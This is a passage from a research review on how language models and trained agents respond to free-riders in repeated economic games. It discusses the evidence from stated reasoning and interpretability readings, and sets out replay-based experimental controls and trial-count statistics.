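Language models can also state why they didn't punish. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models played a ten-round public-goods game with the same payoffs and cost of punishment as Teo's, and wrote out their reasoning before each decision. In the first round of one game, Mixtral decided not to punish anyone because punishment might start a cycle of retaliation and undermine cooperation.

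That sounds like forbearance, and the worry could be sensible. A player that gives nothing saves 12 tokens per round. Five punishment points remove 15 tokens, enough to make free-riding unprofitable, and cost the punisher 5. If the free-rider reforms and gives all 20 tokens from then on, the punisher gains 8 per round, or 72 over the nine remaining rounds. By the threshold in "Foragers that tolerate theft", punishing is worthwhile if the chance of reform is above about 7%. But if a free-rider that doesn't reform retaliates with five points in every later round, the punisher loses another 135 tokens, and the chance of reform has to be above 68%.

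Mixtral's statement is still not evidence of forbearance towards a free-rider, because everyone had contributed in that round. With no free-rider to punish, a model inclined to retaliate and a passive one would both have held back. The statement included the fact that everyone had contributed, and at most it described a plan to watch for free-riding before deciding whether to punish. Only a later round with a free-rider could show whether Mixtral followed that plan.

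Mixtral may also have been repeating a warning from its prompt when it gave this reason. The models had played simpler games before this one, and Claude Opus 4.1 had written strategic lessons from the results. The researchers added these lessons to the models' prompts. Claude's instructions for writing them included a sample lesson warning that indiscriminate punishment creates destructive cycles.

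In a longer series of games, Madmoun and Lahlou gave the lessons to other models and classified 62% of their reasoning as "learned pessimism", such as expecting inevitable betrayal. When they replaced the lessons with bland advice to consider the options carefully, this fell below 5%, and average earnings rose from 154 tokens to 251. So the lessons changed the models' play as well as their explanations. A model can act on a reason it picked up from its prompt, but that reason shows little about how the model would behave without the prompt.

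Another example comes closer to forbearance. A Qwen model noticed that the lowest contributor had given 10 tokens when the average was 13. It considered spending 10 tokens to remove 30 from that player, decided that this wasn't worth it, and kept the option of punishing later. However, the prompt had asked it to decide whether punishment was worthwhile, and it seems to have considered only a very large punishment for a small shortfall. In the same experimental condition, a DeepSeek model punished a player who had also given 10 tokens, reasoning that spending 1 token to remove 3 was a good investment. Both models argued from costs and benefits but reached opposite decisions, so such an argument is weak evidence about what produced the choice.

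A model's stated reason for not punishing is better evidence of forbearance if the model has correctly identified a free-rider and its behaviour changes when the reason no longer applies. If the stated reason is fear of a cycle of retaliation, the experimenter can add a rule that punished players can't punish back, while keeping the price of punishment, the free-rider's contribution and the number of rounds the same. A model that was holding back for that reason should then punish more. If it doesn't, and gives a new reason, its stated reasons probably don't drive its behaviour. Testing the model in the final round would be less useful because, although a cycle can't start there, punishment can't bring any future cooperation either.

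Whether a model takes account of the number of rounds left also matters, since the benefit of reform depends on it. When Teo told the 32B Qwen model that it was playing the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Madmoun and Lahlou quote a 72B model from the same family that kept all its tokens because there were no later rounds. That model also wrote that it had been punished heavily despite contributing about as much as everyone else. The 72B model was larger, but it had also written out its reasoning, while Teo's prompts asked only for a number. The answer format may therefore determine whether a model considers later rounds at all.

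### Knowing the limit and exceeding it

GovSim offers the clearest comparison between what a model can work out and how it plays. Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 questions about single months of the game. In one set, the model had to calculate how much of the resource would remain after a given catch. In another, it chose its own catch. In the other two, it had to calculate the largest catch per agent that the resource could sustain, with or without the assumption that everyone takes the same amount. A model can answer the version without the assumption by arithmetic and doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour, although Piatti and colleagues describe it as a test of beliefs about other agents.

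The table compares how often the model answered that last set of questions correctly with how often it chose a sustainable catch when asked on its own, and with how long the resource lasted in play.

| Model and scenario | Found the limit | Chose a sustainable catch | Months survived in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fishery | 100% | 53% | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o, pasture | 93% | 27% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, pollution | 73% | 9% | 9.2 |
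| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 76% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 65% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, pollution | 97% | 3% | 1.0 |

Llama-3-70B nearly always found the limit for the river but almost never kept to it. It may still have been using what it knew, because an agent that expects the others to take too much has reason to take its share while it can. GPT-4o, by contrast, rarely chose a sustainable level of pollution when asked alone, but its groups sustained the river for nine months on average, probably because they could agree on limits by talking.

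Across the models, scores on each set of questions were strongly related to survival in play. Scores on choosing a sustainable catch were the best predictor, accounting for 92% of the variation in survival time. But stronger models tend to do better at everything, so the relationship doesn't show that any model used a particular skill while playing. None of the questions were about who had overfished or what to do about it. They are like the comprehension questions in "Language models that keep cooperating with an exploiter", and a model could answer them all perfectly without being able to identify a free-rider.

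Changing the live game is more informative. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and gave the correct figure. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents then lasted all 12 months in every fishery and pollution run. Curvo and colleagues found the same improvement in the fishery. Since the model could usually calculate the figure itself, it probably hadn't been doing so during play, or hadn't considered what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

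In the pasture scenario, the same sentence made no difference. Llama-3-70B's agents ruined the pasture in the first month of every run, even when given the limit. The model had found that limit in 97% of questions when told to assume that everyone took the same amount.

If a model passes a separate test of a skill but doesn't use the skill in live play, the test shows only that it has the skill in that format. Likewise, a model that can name the free-rider in a written record and explain why a fine would help, when asked, may not be able to do so in play. To find out whether it can, an experimenter has to put a free-rider in the group, give the model an effective way to punish, and then add the missing steps to the live prompt one at a time, starting with the free-rider's name.

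## Reading a model's belief about its opponent

To check what a language model has inferred about its opponent before it chooses a move, a researcher can interrupt its written reasoning at any point and ask who it is playing and what move it would make itself.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a November 2026 study led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert of Columbia University, reads beliefs about the opponent from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, 50 against each of five scripts. The scripts were always cooperate, always defect, random choice, tit-for-tat, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the model defects once and then defects forever. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model was told only that there was a 70% chance of another round. The prompt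 showed the ten most recent rounds and gave no hint of the opponent's strategy.

### Three ways to look inside a decision

Tirapongprasert and colleagues split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and asked a multiple-choice question, either which of the five types the opponent was or whether the model would cooperate or defect. They read the probability the model gave to each possible answer rather than waiting for a written reply. This produced a belief reading and an action reading before the reasoning began and after every sentence.

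Their second tool removes one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in later sentences. Nearby sentences affect each other more, so the researchers counted an effect only if it was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart. In round 14 of one game against the constant cooperator, the model's eleventh sentence stated that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round. The model's belief that its opponent was a constant cooperator began to rise at that point, and removing that sentence changed the predictions in the later sentences where the belief settled.

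The third tool, the Jacobian lens, is used to look for ideas the model doesn't write down. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers called activations. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words the model produces, then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. At any point in the reasoning, it gives a ranked list of words the model is ready to produce, whether or not it produces them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues searched the top 20 words at each point for seven families of concepts, one of which includes "punish", "retaliate" and "vengeance".

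### Recognition without response

The table compares the readings before any reasoning with those after all of it.

| Opponent | Best action | Names opponent correctly, before | Names opponent correctly, after | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | Defect | 0.017 | 0.878 | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| Constant defector | Defect | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.342 | 0.936 |
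| Random player | Defect | 0.000 | 0.261 | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Grim trigger | Depends on history | 0.097 | 0.207 | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 0.493 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.352 |

Before reasoning, the model almost always identified the constant defector correctly, yet it gave its own defection a probability of only about a third. It seemed inclined to cooperate despite having identified its opponent.

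Most of the usual explanations don't fit. Forbearance makes no sense against a constant defector, and with only one other player it's trivial to tell who defected. If the early answer reflects real recognition, the model had also detected the defection but lacked the step from recognising a defector to defecting. Its reasoning seems to have supplied that step. Accuracy rose by only 0.05 during the reasoning, while the probability of defecting rose by 0.59. The model was therefore able to respond all along, much like the model that improved after a one-sentence reminder in "Language models that keep cooperating with an exploiter".

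However, the model never acted on its early readings. The researchers forced an answer from a model that had learned to reason first, which put it in an unfamiliar situation. In the actual games, it did defect against constant defectors. The early readings are therefore more relevant to models that have to answer immediately.

The early preference for cooperating may also have had more to do with the order of the actions in the game prompt than with the opponent. The prompt always mentioned "Cooperate" before "Defect", and some models favour whichever action comes first. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found this bias in simple two-action games. The model often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was listed first, but a much lower probability when it was listed second. Swapping the order of the two words would show whether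 the same bias affected the Columbia results.

### A possible default answer

The 0.906 accuracy is less impressive if the model answered "constant defector" by default. A model that always gave that answer would be right every time in this row and wrong in all the others, without using the record. The early accuracies for the constant cooperator, the random player and grim trigger (0.017, 0.000 and 0.097) look close to that pattern.

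The model's answer wasn't completely fixed, since it correctly said "tit-for-tat" about half the time in the tit-for-tat row. Perhaps it said "tit-for-tat" when the record contained plenty of cooperation and "constant defector" otherwise. If so, it was detecting defection but couldn't tell a constant defector from someone who defects half the time.

Settling this would require the false-alarm rates, meaning how often the model answered "constant defector" before reasoning when it faced each of the other four opponents. The study doesn't report them, and the accuracies in the table allow a rate as high as 0.98 for the constant cooperator and 1.00 for the random player. A rate of 0.05 for the constant cooperator would clearly show that the model detects defection. If the rate were 0.90, the 0.906 would mean very little, because the model would be giving the same answer almost as often about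 an opponent that had never defected. The random player's rate would show whether the model also distinguishes constant defection from occasional defection.

The first round offers an even simpler check. The record is empty and the prompt is the same in all 250 games, so the reading taken before the model reasons must be the same too. That reading is the model's default, and the researchers should already have it.

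Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, show how much it can matter to compare a model's answers with a fixed answer. In their hide-and-seek game, the seeker wins by matching the other player's choice and the hider wins by avoiding it. The model's opponents were programs that formed beliefs about what it would do, and the researchers could read those beliefs exactly. When GPT-5.4 had to report the program's belief from the history of play, its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have gotten by answering "50%" every time.

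GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct belief than at forming one. In a separate test with 54 decisions per condition, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time on its own and 96.3% of the time when Xie and colleagues gave it the program's true belief, which is much like supplying a defector label. This is the opposite of recognising a defector but failing to respond, so the Columbia pattern shouldn't be generalised to other models and games.

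The action readings raise another doubt because they differed little between the two opponents. Before reasoning, the model gave defection a probability of 0.34 against the constant defector and 0.27 against the constant cooperator, a contrast of 0.07. After reasoning, the probabilities were 0.94 and 0.83, a contrast of 0.10. Reasoning made the model far more likely to defect against both, including the one that had never harmed it.

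Defecting is the best response to both opponents, so a model maximizing its points would also play this way. The rise to 0.936 therefore isn't evidence of retaliation in particular. A better comparison is with an opponent that rewards cooperation, and tit-for-tat is the only script that always does.

### Mistaking tit-for-tat for a constant defector

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat, lowering its probability of cooperating, the best action, from 0.713 to 0.352. After reasoning, the average probability it gave to the right opponent fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

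Tit-for-tat defects only after the model has defected, so its defections are retaliation. But as mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook it for a constant defector and kept defecting. An experimenter who counted how often the model defected after its opponent did would credit the model with retaliating, when it had misidentified the opponent and was punishing it for retaliating.

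In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had given the correct one earlier in its reasoning. In the tenth round of one game, its belief that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat was close to 1 from about the 50th sentence to the 67th. The model then revisited one of its own earlier defections, and within eight sentences the belief had disappeared and the probability of defecting had started to rise. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that the model expressed less confusion as the games went on, whether or not its belief was correct.

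Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because the prompt showed only ten rounds. When both players defected in all ten, tit-for-tat and grim trigger looked exactly like a constant defector.

The model could still have cooperated to find out whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat. With a 70% chance of another round, a player that stays in mutual defection can expect 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, switching to cooperation earns nothing this round but 3 points in every later one, for an expected total of 0.7 × 3/(1 − 0.7) = 7 points. The player has to cooperate twice before it sees whether the opponent has responded, so against a constant defector it can expect to lose 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 points. Trying cooperation therefore gives a higher expected score if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 32%. So continuing to defect could have been a mistake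 even if the model was right to be unsure of its opponent.

### Does the belief cause the action?

In the Columbia study, the model's belief usually settled before its action. Against constant defectors, the belief reading typically stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 88% against tit-for-tat. The action reading typically didn't settle until 98%. The researchers also ran a Granger test, which checks whether changes in one series help predict later changes in another. Belief predicted action better than action predicted belief for all five opponents, and the difference was largest for the constant cooperator and the constant defector.

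A Granger test measures prediction, though, not causation. Reading the record could have changed the model's belief first and its action later, without the belief affecting the action. The prompt also told the model to think first about what its opponent was likely to do and then about which action would serve it best, so its reasoning may simply have followed the instructions.

Removing sentences is closer to a causal test because it changes the model's input. But it only shows that a sentence affects what comes later, which doesn't establish that a belief about the opponent determines the move. It can also miss real effects, because if the model reads the record three times, deleting one reading may change little.

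The unspoken concepts don't establish what the model believes about its opponent either. Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided each round's reasoning into 40 equal parts and counted the parts in which the lens detected each family of words. Punishment-related words appeared in 55.8% of parts against the constant defector, the lowest share for any opponent, and in 74.2% against the random player. In 70.6% of rounds, these words appeared in the lens but never in the written reasoning.

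The researchers interpret words like "punish" mainly as worries about being punished, though one might instead conclude that the model defected against the constant defector to protect itself and not to punish. We can't tell from the lens which reading is right. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, it shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together, so "punish" could refer to either player.

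The percentages also need a baseline, because any family of words has many chances to appear in a list of 20 words at every point. Counting the same words while the model solves an unrelated problem would provide one. Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens on much larger models and found that readings from roughly the first third of the layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Some of the Columbia examples come from layer 8 of 48, which is within the first third.

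A stronger test would be to change the belief inside the model and check whether its move changes too. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work, removing families of concepts from the activations at the point where a belief solidifies to see whether the model can recover from a mistaken one. Tit-for-tat would be the best opponent for this test. If the belief drives the move, weakening the model's belief that the opponent always defects should make it cooperate more. The best action is the same against a constant cooperator and a constant defector, so swapping one belief for the other might change nothing even if the model relied on it completely.

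Sobotka and colleagues have already tried something similar with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained a simple formula, called a probe, to identify the opponent's strategy from a model's activations. The probes were usually more accurate than the models were when asked directly. But a probe may find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also pushed the activations towards a different belief and compared the model's play with its play when that belief was true.

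In repeated two-action games, this moved play in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, gpt-oss 20B barely beat chance. So internal beliefs do affect how these models play, but not very reliably. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, which makes them a good comparison for the early Columbia readings. Acting optimally on the beliefs the probes found would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games. This is better evidence than the 0.906 that models recognize how an opponent plays without responding to it, although the opponents here chose moves with fixed probabilities and were not specifically defectors.

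In the fifteenth round, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest for the probes to read from Llama's activations, and the middle moves were the hardest. If a model ignores a single defection planted in the record, the experimenter should therefore try moving it to a different round before concluding that the model isn't disposed to retaliate.

### What models write before they move

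Asking a model to explain its move is much easier. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) collected nearly 32,000 such explanations from seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. The players were classic strategies and now-old models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompt gave the full record of the match and asked for reasoning, followed by a single letter for the move.

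In one match against a random player, Claude 3 Haiku wrote that it had just cooperated while its opponent defected, leaving it with 0 points and the opponent with 5. It concluded that defecting was the opponent's best strategy. But it decided to cooperate again, because the match would probably continue and cooperating might build a lasting relationship.

An OpenAI model made the same choice in a different match after the same kind of opponent had defected. Its explanation was that both players had cooperated in all four rounds so far, which was false. Someone who saw only the moves couldn't tell these cases apart. Taken at face value, the explanations suggest that the model knowingly chose not to retaliate in the first case and failed to notice the defection in the second.

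Claude's reasoning wasn't very good, however. It expected to earn 3 points by cooperating, although it had just argued that its opponent should defect, which would leave Claude with nothing. In that tournament, Claude defected about 37% of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, compared with about 1% of the time after mutual cooperation. So the single explanation shows that the model could register a defection and still cooperate, but it doesn't show that the model had no disposition to retaliate.

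Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models, a Gemini model and Claude 3 Haiku, code a random 10% of the explanations. Claude 3 Haiku was also one of the players. The coders recorded whether each explanation mentioned how long the match might last and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent.

The coders agreed on the second question 86.6% of the time, but they would have agreed about 66% of the time by chance, because Gemini answered "yes" for 73.0% of the explanations and Claude for 85.5%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the question about time. The paper's methods section gives a single figure of 0.79, which matches neither. The coders disagreed because Gemini answered "yes" only when an explanation stated an explicit theory, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", whereas Claude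 accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's moves.

That loose definition affects one of the paper's main results. After an opponent defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76.2% of the time if they modelled the opponent in their explanation and never if they didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as strong evidence that modelling the opponent makes retaliation possible. But a model that retaliates will naturally write something like "they defected, so I will too", which Claude would count as modelling, so some of the correlation may come from the coding. Also, only about 23 explanations were in the group without modelling.

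Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that the model reaches its decision by writing the explanation. They point out that the OpenAI model falsely described past play as mutual cooperation, and say it would more likely have defected if it had chosen its move from the real record and made up an explanation afterwards. The argument is reasonable, but the model might have misread the record before it wrote anything, and the misreading could have produced both the explanation and the move. It might also have been inclined to cooperate anyway and written a history to match.

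Putting the explanation first doesn't solve this problem. Xie and colleagues note that although a model can use what it has already written, this doesn't show that a prediction it wrote caused its choice. The Columbia results are another reason for caution, because the lens often picked up words about punishment that the model never wrote.

The explanations would be more useful here if they were coded for whether the model noticed that its opponent had defected, which neither of the codes records. A program could compare each statement about past moves with the actual record, then count how often a model cooperated after misreading a defection and how often it cooperated after describing one correctly. Payne and Alloui-Cros call misreadings rare but don't give a rate.

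An experimenter could also edit the model's explanation before it chooses its move. In the OpenAI example, the experimenter would replace the false claim that both players had always cooperated with a correct account of the last round, delete the conclusion that followed, and let the model continue. If the model then defected, the false claim had probably influenced its original choice. If it still cooperated, and did so just as often after a written reminder of every earlier defection, its explanation would be a poor guide to why it hadn't retaliated.

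## Combining the controls into one test

No single control can separate all four explanations, and an agent can have more than one problem, so an experimenter needs to run several controls on the same agent. The five-player pool game provides a simple example. Each contribution returns 0.6 to every player, and a fine takes 0.7 each from the punisher and its target. The agent under test plays with three of its usual partners and one co-player that the experimenter controls. Everyone contributes for five rounds. In round 6 the controlled player withholds its contribution, and the experimenter records whether the agent fines it immediately or stops contributing in round 7.

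### The steps and their order

The positive control comes first because the later results mean little without it. The experimenter puts a hand-written punisher in the agent's place to confirm that the set-up registers its fines. The agent then gets the easiest case, in which a familiar partner holds back, an extra input names that partner, and fining it is free and certain to work. If the agent retaliates here, something about the ordinary game is stopping it, and the experimenter uses the middle steps to find out what. If it doesn't, it probably lacks either the disposition or the ability, and only the last step can help show which.

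The experimenter next runs a matched-history replay that changes only the defection. The replay measures the retaliation contrast under ordinary conditions, which is the baseline for every later step.

The third step labels the defector for the agent. If retaliation returns, the agent wasn't too confused to respond. If it doesn't, the agent may still be confused, so the fourth step replaces the defector with a harmless unfamiliar co-player and measures how well the agent plays.

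The fifth step makes retaliation more worthwhile by lowering the cost of a fine to 0.1 and having the defector contribute again once someone has fined it. The agent recovers the cost of the fine in one round, since the defector's contribution returns 0.6. This step comes after the label because a cheaper fine doesn't help an agent that can't tell whom to fine.

Instruction, reward and brief training come last, because they change the agent's task or the agent itself.

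Every run starts from a saved copy of the same agent, so an early step can't affect a later one. The order matters only for interpreting the results, and an experimenter with enough computing time could run all the steps at once. The table shows what to expect from an agent with exactly one problem.

| Step | No disposition | Detection or attribution failure | Confusion | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
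| Positive control | No retaliation | Retaliation | Retaliation | Retaliation |
| Matched-history replay | No contrast, normal play | No contrast, or fines on the wrong players | Little contrast, poor play | Little contrast, normal play |
| Defector label | No change | Retaliation against the named player | Little change | Little change, unless doubt was the reason for holding back |
| Harmless unfamiliar co-player | Normal play | Normal play | Poor play | Normal play |
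| Cheap fine and reforming defector | No change | No change without the label | Little change | Retaliation |
| Instruction to fine whoever held back | Retaliation, if able | Failure without the label | Unreliable | Retaliation |

An agent with no disposition to retaliate and an agent that has one but holds back look almost the same in the replay and with the harmless stranger. Only the positive control and the cheap fine reliably separate them, so a study that leaves out both can't show that the disposition is missing.

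### Replaying the moment of defection

For the replay, the experimenter saves the game at the end of round 5 and runs it forward in three branches. The controlled player contributes in the first, holds back in the second, and contributes in the third, where an accident destroys 3 units of the tripled pool. The agent's return is 3 in the first branch and 2.4 in the other two. The retaliation contrast is the difference in the agent's behavior between the first two branches, and the accident branch shows how much of that difference is a reaction to losing money.

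The saved copy has to include everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, separate the state of the environment, the state of the running program and the history the agent can see. Many trained agents also have a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. *CounterPlay* (2026), which replays traffic situations with simulated drivers, restores this memory for every driver. The copy also needs to include timers, which are easy to forget. The physics puzzles in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) often require sustained contact between objects, so its saved states include how long each pair has been touching. Similarly, in a game where agents punish with a beam, the copy would need to include the time until the beam recharges.

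Restoring a situation that involves randomness requires restoring the position in the sequence of random numbers as well as the seed that generates it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations in which a program's tool calls sometimes failed at random, then restored each one with its original seed. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The original run had already used part of its sequence, while the restored copy started again from the beginning. Five restored copies always agreed with one another because they all had this fault, so comparing copies would not have exposed it. Every difference disappeared once the researchers also restored the position in the sequence.

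The program retried failed calls until they worked, so its final results were the same in all of these tests. An experimenter should therefore compare the restored game with the original move by move, not by final score.

The branches can also share random numbers after the fork, which makes the contrast more precise. *CounterPlay* draws one number between 0 and 1 for each agent at each step and uses it in every branch. Suppose an agent fines with probability 0.30 after a defection and 0.10 otherwise, and does so whenever the number drawn is below that probability. A draw of 0.25 then produces a fine in the defection branch only. With separate draws, the difference between two paired branches has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.30. With shared draws, the difference is 1 in 20% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The experimenter needs about half as many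 trials for the same precision. An agent that fines 30% of the time whether or not anyone defects would give an immediate contrast of zero in every pair.

The other players' moves in round 6 also have to stay the same. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) does this by replacing one simulated firefighter's action and keeping its teammates' actions the same. In the pool game, the usual partners may then react to the defection, and the agent may react to them, so the agent's first response is the cleanest measure.

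The branch without a defection should also be a restored copy, even though the experimenter already has a recording of that game. Any effect of the restart is then present in both branches and cancels out when they are compared. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis of an agent's failure by changing one action and rerunning the task from that point. For its control, which it calls a paired placebo, it puts the agent's original action through the same restoring procedure and lets the agent continue afresh.

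Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that simply editing the record in a language model's prompt can create an impossible situation, in which the history no longer matches the world. If a thief has taken five apples and the experimenter deletes the theft, the record shows no theft but the model is still five apples short. Starting the branches before the defection avoids this mismatch.

Large edits also tend to change more than the partner's behaviour. *The Memory Curse* describes a trust game in which the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in the record with invented mutual cooperation. One model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The record's length stayed the same, so its content must have caused the change. But the researchers rewrote the model's own moves as well as its partner's, and a model that simply continues its own pattern would also have cooperated more. An edit that tests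 for retaliation should leave the agent's own moves unchanged.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *From Apology to Action*, using four commercial models. They tell each model the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma and later ask for its next move. The outcomes "you cooperated and your partner defected" and "you both cooperated" differ only in the partner's move, so comparing the responses to them varies nothing else. However, before the next move, both players decide whether to apologise and see each other's decision, so that move may be a response to the apology. The stated outcome also doesn't come from a real game.

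Exact replay may be impossible with a model hosted on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of answers matched. A system they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls. An experimenter using a hosted model has to run each branch many times and compare rates.

### One betrayal in round 6

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, the quantity-setting study mentioned in "Foragers that tolerate theft", contains part of this design. Each player's profit is its quantity times the difference between 15 and the total quantity. Two copies of Gemini Pro started at 5.0, where neither gains by changing its quantity alone, and by round 5 both had cut to 3.75, which gives them the highest joint profit. In round 6, one player was forced to raise its quantity to 5.625, the most profitable one-off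 defection, and the other responded with 5.0. In round 7, the first player was forced to make a conciliatory cut to 2.5, and the other then went back to 3.75.

The researchers call this tit-for-tat retaliation and forgiveness. With the defector at 5.625, producing 5.0 instead of 3.75 cuts the defector's profit from 31.6 to 24.6, so it counts as retaliation. But it also raises the model's own profit from 21.1 to 21.9, so it is almost entirely a withdrawal of cooperation. The model could have earned at most 22.0, so it gave up about 0.1 to punish the defector, if it meant to punish at all.

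The study lacked a matched run without the betrayal, although the model would probably have stayed at 3.75. It also lacked a run with a harmless surprise, which is a more serious gap. The model responded to the betrayal with 5.0, which was also its opening move, so it may return to 5.0 whenever something unexpected happens, much as the pricing algorithms fell back to a similar price after any disturbance. Forcing the other player down by the same amount, to 1.875, would test this. The model might also have returned to 3.75 without the conciliatory move, so the study needed a branch in which the defector stayed at 5.625 for another round.

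The researchers also illustrate only one run, and they infer a lot from it. Their model of the agent has one weight for concern about the other player's profit and another for dislike of unequal quantities. A single choice gives one equation, which can't determine both weights. They set the concern to 0 and calculated a dislike of 1.0, which they interpret as punishment. A concern of 0.1 and a dislike of 1.9 would fit the same choice exactly.

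The prompt's wording could matter too. A prompt the researchers print for their other game tells the agent to punish a player who exploits it. If the model had a similar instruction here, its response would be evidence that it can retaliate, but not that it is disposed to do so unprompted.

### Causes that hide each other

Adding the label and the cheap fine one at a time to a good replay can badly mislead the experimenter if the agent has several weaknesses. In an invented example, an agent detects a defection with probability 0.9, identifies the defector with probability 0.5 if it has detected the defection, and is willing to fine with probability 0.2 if it knows whom to fine. It retaliates only if all three happen, so its retaliation rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. The label raises the first two probabilities to 1. A cheap fine and a reforming defector raise the third to 0.8.

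| | Ordinary fine and defector | Cheap fine and reforming defector |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Label | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If the experimenter changes one thing at a time, the label adds 0.11 to the retaliation rate and the better incentive adds 0.27. Neither change alone brings the rate to 40%. Combining them adds 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the sum of the separate gains. An experimenter who never combined them might conclude that the agent mostly lacks the disposition to retaliate, when it would retaliate four times out of five if it knew whom to fine and had a good reason to.

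The problem is worse when one probability is very low. If willingness were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the label would raise the rate from 0.009 to 0.02. More than a third of experiments with 50 labelled trials would then produce no retaliation, and the experimenter could wrongly rule out an attribution failure. With the better incentive, the same label would raise the rate from 0.36 to 0.80.

So the experimenter should run all four combinations, which also test whether the three probabilities are separate. If they are, the label should multiply the rate by the same factor whatever the incentive. Here the factor is about 2.2 in both columns. If it is much larger with the ordinary fine, the label probably does more than supply a name. An agent that holds back for fear of fining an innocent player would show this pattern, because being certain who is guilty makes it more willing to fine.

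Adding a familiar and an unfamiliar version of the co-player ("Agents confused by unfamiliar opponents") doubles the number of combinations to eight. At 200 trials each, the test needs 1,600 trials, which take little compute in most simulations but could take a lot with a large language model.

### What no retaliation in 50 trials rules out

An agent that never retaliates in 50 trials may still do so occasionally. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no retaliation in 50 independent trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.058, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials.

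Whether 6% is small enough depends on what the experiment is testing. An equivalence margin is the largest contrast that the experimenter will treat as negligible, and the experimenter has to choose it before seeing the data. In the pool game, a player that holds back gains 0.4. If each of the other four fines it with probability p, it expects to lose 4 × 0.7 × p, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.14. An experimenter testing whether retaliation could deter a one-round defection might therefore choose a margin of 0.10. Testing whether the agent has any disposition to retaliate would require a much smaller margin.

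The experimenter can conclude that the contrast is negligible only if its whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. A nonsignificant result is not enough. Suppose the agent fines in 10% of trials with a defection and 10% of trials without one. With 50 trials of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.12, which is too wide for a margin of 0.10. With 200 of each, it runs from about −0.06 to +0.06, which fits inside the margin.

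All of this assumes independent trials, and trials with one trained agent are independent only in a limited sense. If the policy involves no randomness, 50 replays from the same saved state are a single trial repeated 50 times. Even with varied states, 50 trials describe only that one agent, and training the same way again might produce a different one. When Piche and colleagues taught a model to defend itself, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If half of all training runs produced a punisher, an experimenter who tested a single agent would have an even chance of picking one that never punishes, and further trials with that agent would not reveal that other runs produce punishers.

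Ten separately trained agents are better, but still not many. If none of the ten punishes, up to about 26% of training runs could still produce punishers. Adding trials per agent helps less than one might expect. With m trials for each agent, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision is roughly

effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between agents. Ten agents with 50 trials each give 500 trials, but if ρ is 0.5 these are worth only about 20.

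The wildfire study has 256 cases from eight trained agents, and it sensibly estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole agents, together with all their episodes. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's repaired replay, none of the 24 restored situations diverged, which would usually put the upper limit on the divergence rate at 14% (by a slightly stricter convention). But they warn that this limit doesn't strictly apply, because it is meant for random samples and they picked the situations to cover certain combinations of settings.

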